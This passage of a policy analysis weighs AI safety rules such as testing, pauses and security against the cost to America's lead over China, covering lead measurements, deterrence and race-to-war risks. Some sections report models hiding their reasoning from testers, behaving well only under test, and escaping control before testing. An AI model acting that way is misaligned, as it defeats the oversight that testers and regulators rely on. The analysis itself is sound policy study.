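A regulator can sometimes say more about how much a rule would change the risk of extinction than about the total risk, because a rule has to work through particular steps. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) criticizes writers on catastrophic risk for seldom explaining how today's systems would cause mass harm. He maps the path from a hazard, such as a dangerous ability, through an event to the resulting harm. An analyst can then ask where on the path a rule would intervene.

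Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 10% and that half of it comes from models that a testing rule would cover. Suppose also that testers would recognize 40% of the dangerous ones and the regulator would stop 80% of those. The rule then removes 10% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points. In the earlier break-even example, the rule cut the risk under the home country's lead by 4 points. If it had cut that risk by only 1.6 points, it would not have been worth the lost lead at G = 0.1. To be worthwhile, this testing rule would therefore have to give up less lead.

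None of these inputs has a reliable value yet, least of all for AI that improves itself. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about how self-improvement would turn out. But each input is narrower than the question of whether humanity will survive, and evidence can inform estimates of some of them.

### Independent testing before release

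Testing could lower the risk if outside experts found a dangerous ability or tendency, and the developer then fixed it or the regulator blocked the model. Outside experts matter because a company under commercial pressure may interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor. A developer that expects a strict test may also take more care from the start.

Recent evidence suggests that it is getting harder to test whether a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. Testers rely on that reasoning to check whether a model behaves well only during tests. If they can no longer see it, passing a test is weaker evidence that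 the model will behave well in use.

A test before release can also come too late. A laboratory may use a model in its own research for months before applying to release it, and the model could escape control before the required test. To address this risk, a rule would have to require tests before internal use. Even those tests could not prove that a model is safe, and a false pass might make everyone less careful.

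### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards and run it without oversight. Better security prevents this, and Chin lists it among the measures against deliberate misuse. Some of the barriers that keep intruders out would also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. A developer that doesn't fear theft may be more willing to pause over a warning sign, because a rival can't use the pause to catch up with stolen work.

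There is little direct evidence, since nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from stolen models. If most of it comes from the original developers, even perfect protection against theft would lower it only slightly. Security can fail against an employee with legitimate access or a determined foreign intelligence service, and it can't stop a careless rival from building its own equivalent model. Strict secrecy might even do harm if it kept out independent researchers who would have found a flaw.

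### A slower pace

Slowing development gives people more time to prepare for each new level of ability. The laboratory employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) want the option of using that time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

The panel's forecasts are the nearest thing to an expert estimate of how much the pace of AI progress affects the risk of catastrophe. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

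A rule would probably lower the chance of extinction by much less than 8 percentage points. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers, which implies a far greater slowdown than a delay of a year or two. Progress in that scenario might also be slow because of technical obstacles that could make AI less dangerous. A rule would slow development without creating those obstacles.

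AI researchers have disagreed about whether slower AI progress would be better. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Fear of falling behind a rival can't easily explain this split, because respondents had to assume that all projects would change speed equally. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). The questions differed, so the figures don't show how many people changed their minds.

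Faster AI research complicates any attempt to set a pace for AI development, because a rule that allowed one new model every six months would permit a larger jump in capability each time. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in November 2026 that the company's models are improving considerably faster than before, probably in large part because AI helps with the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which one of Anthropic's models made better AI research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models.

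A limit can also fail if its effects are temporary. Companies might keep buying chips and collecting ideas during the limit, then advance unusually fast when it ends. If the limit covers only computing power, better algorithms may let developers build equally capable systems with less of it.

### A full stop

By definition, nobody builds a more capable system while a full stop holds, so the danger from future models during that time is close to zero. It is uncertain how long a stop would hold. If it had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

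An international halt could collapse if a government withdrew or a secret project found a way to train dangerous systems on a small number of chips. People could also make existing models more capable by giving them better tools. After a collapse, developers might race to make up lost time, less cautiously than before. A halt in only one country has a more immediate weakness, since the most advanced work would continue abroad.

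### Whether delay only postpones the danger

Critics of slowing or stopping AI development object that delay doesn't make superintelligence any safer. If someone will build it eventually, and it will be just as dangerous then, a ten-year delay would postpone the catastrophe without lowering the long-run chance of extinction. People alive today would still gain ten years, which is worth something.

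Supporters reply that the value of a delay depends on the safety work people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this dependence. It starts from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if AI advances at full speed and at 40% if developers must first make a convincing case that their systems are safe. The model treats the second policy as a 12-month pause before an 18-month period of very rapid progress.

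The model compares the risk of extinction at full speed with the risk under a pause by using cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H gives an extinction probability of 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.386, which gives 75%. For the probability to drop to 40%, H must fall to about 0.511. It falls because researchers gain safety knowledge during the pause, which makes each later advance less dangerous.

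If they learned nothing, H would stay at 1.386 and the probability at 75%, as the critics say. If the pause produced only half of the required fall, H would be about 0.95 and the probability about 61%. The 75% and the 40% are both assumptions, so the model is no evidence that a pause would work this well. It does show that the objection and the reply differ only in the assumed amount of useful safety work per month of delay.

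That work may achieve little. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence suggests that more time might not be enough. Some alignment problems may also appear only in systems more advanced than today's, in which case researchers could not study them during an early pause. But waiting too long is also dangerous. In the model's full-speed scenario, the hazard rises so steeply that its final rate, if it continued, would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. Safety work has to be finished before that stage to do much good.

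However, AI that speeds up research in general could also speed up safety research, so a month of delay in 2028 might produce more safety research than a month did in 2024. This helps only if people can check the AI's work. Delay also allows time for smaller accidents to serve as warnings. Some of the institute's forecasters expected such accidents to lead to protective rules before a global catastrophe.

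The value of a delay therefore depends on how the government designs it. A fixed 12-month pause ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything, and companies may spend it preparing their next models. A pause that ends when developers meet a stated safety standard gives them a reason to do the safety work, but it may last much longer and shrink the lead more.

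## How much a safety rule costs in technological lead

Complying with a safety rule takes money, skilled staff time and chips that would otherwise train models. This shortens the national lead only if it delays development while a rival keeps advancing. Engineers can keep working while their company publishes a safety policy, but a test they must pass before starting on the next model delays all later work. To keep advancing during the delay, the rival needs chips, researchers and a desire to be first.

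### The American lead in late 2026

US developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recalled that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

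Moonshot followed it in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a broad index 93 days before December 3, 2026.

Other testers find larger gaps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares Chinese and American models directly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair proxy because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

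| Date in 2026 | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models on nine benchmarks (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| May | Open and closed models, general ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| September | Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| October | The Chinese model GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
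| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability (Raschka) | 93 days |

The gap depends heavily on the skill. Kimi K3, which did so well at coding, did badly at hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. By September, however, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded from this that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

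The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. It may keep growing, as Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

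### What the measurements miss

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That could mean a lead of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

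The largest omission from comparisons of public models is unreleased models. Suppose an American laboratory uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese laboratory releases its own after one month. If the public gap is three months, the real gap is six. Outsiders rarely know these delays, so the American lead could plausibly be anywhere from about three months to well over eight.

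Countries with equally capable models can also differ in how much they can use them. One country may have the chips to run ten times as many copies, while the other may use its models in more factories. China, for example, installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate.

### Turning weeks of delay into a share of the lead

The next table compares delays with the 93-day gap and with CAISI's eight months. It assumes that the rival keeps to its own schedule.

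| Delay | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 15% | 6% |
| 6 weeks | 45% | 17% |
| 13 weeks | 98% | 37% |
| 26 weeks | 196% | 75% |

A unilateral halt of three months would use up the whole lead on the smaller estimate and a little over a third of it on the larger one. Testing each model for two weeks would shorten the lead only slightly on either estimate, provided the delays don't accumulate. If engineers can work on the next model during the test, every model comes out two weeks late and the lead stays two weeks shorter. If they have to wait, a country that produces three models a year loses six weeks of its lead each year.

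The break-even test requires converting lost weeks into q, the chance that the rival leads. Suppose that the final margin between the two countries follows a bell curve centered on today's lead, with a standard deviation of four months. With a three-month lead, q is 23%. A two-week delay raises it to 27%, and a three-month delay raises it to 50%. With an eight-month lead, q is only 2%, and the same delays raise it to 3% and 11%. In this model, the rise in q from 20% to 30% in the earlier break-even example corresponds to a delay of between five and six weeks. A light testing rule would probably cause a shorter delay than that.

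### What light rules cost

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known estimate for light rules in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

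Alexander bases his estimate of the cost of safety testing on the budgets of two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a company would spend $25 million on similar work. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise this to about 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, which would be outside audits and checks on where chips are located.

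He then assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2% more, the tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8-fold. If lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, the United States loses three to six days. Alexander concedes that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that there may be ten such rules. A 10% increase in costs would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 days, and a doubling would shorten it by 110 to 220 days, which is more than Raschka's 93-day gap.

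Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, had also argued that testing is too cheap, relative to training, to slow innovation. But training may cost less than Alexander supposed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If a training run costs $500 million, $25 million of testing adds 5% to that cost.

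A deeper objection is that money is the wrong measure. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which has about 2.5% of the company's staff (2,000 of 80,000) but slows the business by far more than that. Every new check creates meetings, approvals and caution among people who never deal with the regulator. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008. This seems right about large organizations, though nobody has measured the effect in an AI laboratory. Laboratories already do much of the relevant safety testing voluntarily, so requiring it by law may add little delay.

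Stricter rules reduce the lead by more than Alexander's range. Readers who replied to him on Astral Codex Ten objected that checking the location of chips would require companies to redesign how they sell them and run data centers. One also pointed to a common proposal to cap training runs at the size of the last frontier models. The cap would hold developers back more each year, because they would own more and more chips that they could not use in a single run.

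Alexander also assumes that China is content to follow closely and win on applications. Kyle Chan likewise told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. If so, China may make little use of an American delay. Strange Loop Canon argues that this assumption is unstable because the head of DeepSeek believes in superintelligence and the Chinese government can redirect capital quickly.

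### Chips, ideas, copying and theft

Safety rules affect the lead much less than access to chips does. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Direct sales of advanced American chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold. By Alexander's conversion from computing power to time, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months, compared with a few days for the safety laws.

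That conversion probably overstates what chips alone can do, because a tenfold advantage has not produced a measured lead of one to two years. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities, and ideas cross borders more easily than chips. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for experiments. A rule that takes up researchers' time or interrupts their experiments could therefore reduce the lead by more than its budget suggests.

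Followers can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. A September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation and describes networks of fraudulent accounts that harvested the answers. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from a new architecture.

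Recent releases give some support to both accounts. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator She Zongming (2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese models after American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap again, which he takes as evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend wholly on copying. Moonshot could have used answers it collected from American models before the defenses were strengthened, but distillation is probably only one of several causes of the progress.

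A safety rule shortens the leader's lead by less when followers copy the leader, because the rule slows them too. If an American release slips by four weeks and this delays a Chinese follower by two, the lead shrinks by two weeks. If the rule delays only the release while work continues inside the laboratory, the real lead may grow, since the follower has to wait for new answers to copy.

Theft can shorten a lead, because a thief who copies a finished model skips the work of building it. If a rival eight months behind stole a model one month after its completion, the lead in that model would be only one month. Alexander therefore thinks that safety laws might lengthen the American lead, since SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models. Strange Loop Canon replies that laboratories already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress does not seem to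 come from stolen models.

### Whether deregulation buys a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and central to his case is how easily rivals catch up. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A government that scraps its safeguards for such a lead gives them up permanently for an advantage that disappears within months.

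Alexander relies mostly on evidence from other industries to estimate the effect on innovation. He cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and encouraged some cleaner technology. One of his readers replied that the European Union also expected its AI rules to help its companies, and its AI industry is weak. Another attributed that weakness to Europe's economy, culture and general regulation. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI safety rules, so the size of the slowdown remains uncertain.

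Abiri argues persuasively that any one model gives only a brief advantage. But American companies have kept the overall lead since 2023 by replacing each model before rivals that matched it could build further. A country that stopped for long would lose that lead, so it matters how long a safety rule delays the next model. Abiri's argument supports keeping modest safeguards more strongly than it supports a long unilateral halt.

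### When small delays compound

The argument that every week of delay matters is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every 12 months. The leader's AI is then 1.19 times as capable as the rival's. If capability instead doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Delaying the leader by half a month lowers the ratio from 1.19 to 1.16 in the slow case and from 8 to 5.7 in the fast one. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before suggests the doubling time is already falling.

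The lead in months shrinks by the same half month in both cases. A commenter on Strange Loop Canon similarly argued that a leader whose AI is a million times more capable may still be only a few months ahead, and that a rival whose AI improves itself faster could overtake it. That argument would fail if the leader used its brief superiority to shut the rival out, for example by buying up the supply of chips. So how much a short delay matters depends on whether a temporary gap in capability can become a permanent advantage.

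How much a safety rule reduces a technological lead also depends on which stage it delays. A test before internal use reduces the lead more than a test before public release, because it interrupts the research that is speeding up progress.

### The lead as a reserve for safety

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would save the lead for the period when AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly, because he expects the danger to be greatest then. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on alignment and still be first, while a country two months ahead could not. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* favors a larger American lead for the same reason, adding that the United States could then spend time on safety without needing an international agreement.

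On this view, a country that uses up weeks of its lead on a delay today cannot use them for another delay later. However, a lead left unused can still shrink through theft, copying or a rival's own discoveries, and nobody can be sure how much remains. If officials believed their country was eight months ahead and paused for six, but the real lead was three, the rival would end up three months ahead.

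A company can't use a national lead for safety by pausing alone, because its nearest competitors may also be American. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google both scored 53. If Anthropic had paused alone, it would soon have lost its place to another American company, and the country would have gained little extra safety from its lead. A government could make all its companies pause together, but each company, and probably the military, would warn that the rival country was close.

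She Zongming observes that the leading American companies called for a brake on frontier AI and then released one flagship model after another in September and October 2026. Anthropic did hold Mythos Preview back from general release, but withholding a model from customers is much easier than pausing development, because the company can keep using it to build the next one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar hacking abilities spread without safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, that gap had shrunk from 6–10 months in early 2025 to 4–7 months.

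The value of a reserve therefore depends on the chance that anyone will use it. If leaders have a six-month reserve but only a 25% chance of using it for safety, it is worth a month and a half of safety work on average. A rule requiring two months of safety work now would produce more, though that work might be less useful than work done a few years later on more advanced systems.

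## What a country loses if its rival gets there first

In the break-even test, G is the strategic loss a country suffers if its rival leads and humanity survives. Estimates of G differ so much partly because "leading" can mean anything from having models that are a few months better to being strong enough to dictate terms to everyone else. The table below gives a rough judgment of the four main parts of this loss in each of these two cases.

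| Part of the loss | Rival stays a few months ahead | Rival gains a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Economic position | Likely but modest, and mostly reversible | Very likely, large and hard to reverse |
| Military disadvantage | Likely, mainly in cyber operations and limited wars, and partly reversible | Certain, and perhaps permanent |
| Coercion | Possible over minor interests, unlikely over vital ones | Likely over anything the rival wants |
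| Lasting authoritarian control | Unlikely outside the rival's own borders | Possible, depending on the rival's aims, and perhaps permanent |

The blogger thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most kinds of work, a country's economic power will depend on how much AI it can run, much as it now depends on labor. A country whose models are a few months behind can still run many of them. It also benefits from its rival's progress, because it can buy the rival's products, including drugs that AI discovers. Most countries are in a weaker position. An essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), cites World Bank figures that put a few rich countries' share at 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Which superpower leads may matter less to countries like Kenya or Peru than whether either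 superpower will share its progress with them.

The military loss could be more serious. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the think tank RAND, James Fearon compares AI on the battlefield with the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could, for example, help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders more on the whole, since attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. The weaker side could later adopt the same tools, but it might not regain the territory it had lost.

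Coercion works best against countries that can't hit back. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but Fearon notes that it has been unable to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. A rival with better AI would have similar trouble forcing a nuclear-armed country to give up anything vital. Brazil and Vietnam have no nuclear weapons to deter such a rival, and Japan relies on an American promise to defend it, which might become less believable if the rival had a large technological lead.

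Lasting authoritarian control from abroad would be the largest loss and the hardest to reverse, but a small lead in AI would not be enough to cause it. The rival would have to conquer the country or manipulate its politics. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks AI propaganda is more likely to leave people divided and distrustful.

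### How much depends on a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no such advantage, because other countries could resist together and perhaps catch up.

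The expected loss from a rival's lead, G, depends heavily on p, the chance that the lead becomes decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction counts as a loss of 1, a rival's ordinary lead as 0.01, and a decisive one as 0.5. Then G = 0.01(1 − p) + 0.5p, which is about 0.03 at p = 5% and about 0.40 at p = 80%. The safety rule in the earlier break-even example was worthwhile as long as G stayed below 0.27, which here means p below about 53%. Someone who considers a decisive defeat as bad as extinction would replace 0.5 with 1 and reject the rule once p exceeded about 26%.

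Aschenbrenner gives the strongest case for a high p. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that authoritarian rulers could use it to conquer the world and control their own people completely. The reasoning is that AI able to do the work of scientists and engineers would speed up weapons research along with everything else. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress. The leader could then use its superiority to stop anyone else from catching up.

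Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this scenario requires a leap in military power that is too fast for rivals to keep up or intervene, and that also defeats nuclear deterrence.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defense reliable. A first strike requires thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker must destroy 60 submarines and mobile launchers, and AI gives it an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 60 is 0.99^60, or about 55%. There is a 45% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

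The defender can make the attacker's task harder, even without advanced AI. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or put missile submarines in a large lake such as Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of the attacker's submarine hunters. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker, because a bomb can arrive by another route. Russia has worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders.

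He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the winner is the side willing to run the greater risk, not the stronger side. Even if AI doubled the size of its economy and army, a country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that anyone can know whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They liken people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders and generals. Timing may be a more practical weakness in his argument, because a defender could need years to build new submarines while AI improves in months. His conclusion seems sound if the rival's lead in AI is modest, but much less certain if the lead is very large.

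### Whether a lead could last long enough

A decisive advantage might require AI that is many generations better than the rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a country with AI at level 30, which might dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such a gap is hard to open if the rival can steal the leader's models. They cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level stops the best-resourced government hackers. Most AI companies are probably at level 2 or 3.

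Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. Toby Ord concludes from this history that key AI ideas would leak even under that level of security, leaving rival teams close behind. His work is one of 43 that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, all of which draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology.

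New ideas also take time to become military power. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Fearon suggests that the country that reorganizes its defense industry best may benefit most, even if another country built the best AI.

These obstacles would matter less if AI progressed so quickly that stolen models were soon out of date, or if AI could run the factories itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make AI harder to control. A leading country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage over anyone.

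### Whether China is racing

The likelihood of strategic loss also depends on what the rival is trying to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these actors believe the story while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

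Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments in a real race would probably invest far more in frontier AI, stop researchers from moving between countries and keep the best models secret. The US government has loosened its export controls to let Nvidia ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some evidence from Chinese companies suggests a race. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". It seems to him that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

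Official statements in 2026 put more weight on safety and shared benefits. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and for keeping AI safe and controllable. A November essay by 青原 went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI could come to threaten human survival. The essay also condemned export controls and did not call for slower development. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the Foreign Ministry said after a September summit that the two countries had discussed AI in depth, and it encouraged all parties to seek consensus.

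Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, was more combative, saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao doesn't speak for the government, and preventing others from dominating is a more limited aim than seeking dominance.

China's public statements are weak evidence of what its secretive government plans, but they are more consistent with wanting to keep up and profit from AI than with putting everything into reaching superintelligence first. China's aims could change, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling, because an American rush to AGI would give China a reason to rush too.

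### How a race could lead to war

A country that fears its rival will take the lead in AI may attack before that happens. It might sabotage data centers, hack into AI companies or fire missiles at chip factories. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government could prefer the risks of a limited attack to permanent insecurity. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war.

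Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the program, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might lead a country to take a similar risk.

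Whether a country attacks its rival depends largely on what its leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a country might attack to prevent an advantage that its rival could never have obtained. He also notes that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would have little reason to attack.

A race could also lead governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a country that expects to lose its command system in a first strike may want a computer to order the retaliation. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker nuclear powers that are falling behind. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control. According to jacquesthibs, the US Treasury secretary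 said after Trump and Xi met in November 2026 that the two had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for a war to start. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would give both powers another reason to fight over an island whose status they already dispute.

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster race could make war less likely. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do, and that faster, more open development would shorten it. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a country that hopes for a decisive advantage has a strong reason to keep its work secret.

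### The Manhattan Trap

Some advocates of racing want the United States to start a new Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept two of their assumptions, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But they argue that these assumptions make the project self-defeating, because a country would have to get past three dangers to win.

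Racing to build AI that gives a decisive military advantage carries three risks. The first is war. Rivals that can spy on the project can keep pace and erase the lead, but if they can't, they have a reason to attack before it succeeds. The second is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, and progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop controls. The third is concentrated power at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A country could therefore lose its democracy even if it won a race meant to protect it.

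The argument is strongest against people who are sure that the advantage would be decisive. If AI improves gradually, rivals have less reason to attack and engineers have more time to make it safe, but winning is also worth less. But the dangers wouldn't all shrink equally. A misaligned system that had spread through the economy could escape control even if neither country was far ahead, and a ruler needs much less power to dominate unarmed citizens than to disarm a nuclear rival.

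Stopping alone isn't necessarily safe, even if racing is dangerous. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. A government that considers loss of control and a decisive Chinese advantage equally bad will go ahead.

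The answer depends on how bad Chinese domination would be compared with extinction. Suppose that whichever country builds superintelligence has a 10% chance of losing control of it and causing extinction. Holding back then means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Building it is the better choice only if domination is more than 44% as bad as extinction, because 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.44 ≈ 0.10. Katzke and Futerman would avoid this choice through a verifiable agreement, since each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They also note that a country can seek a general lead in technology without rushing to superintelligence.

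### Dangers that winning would not remove

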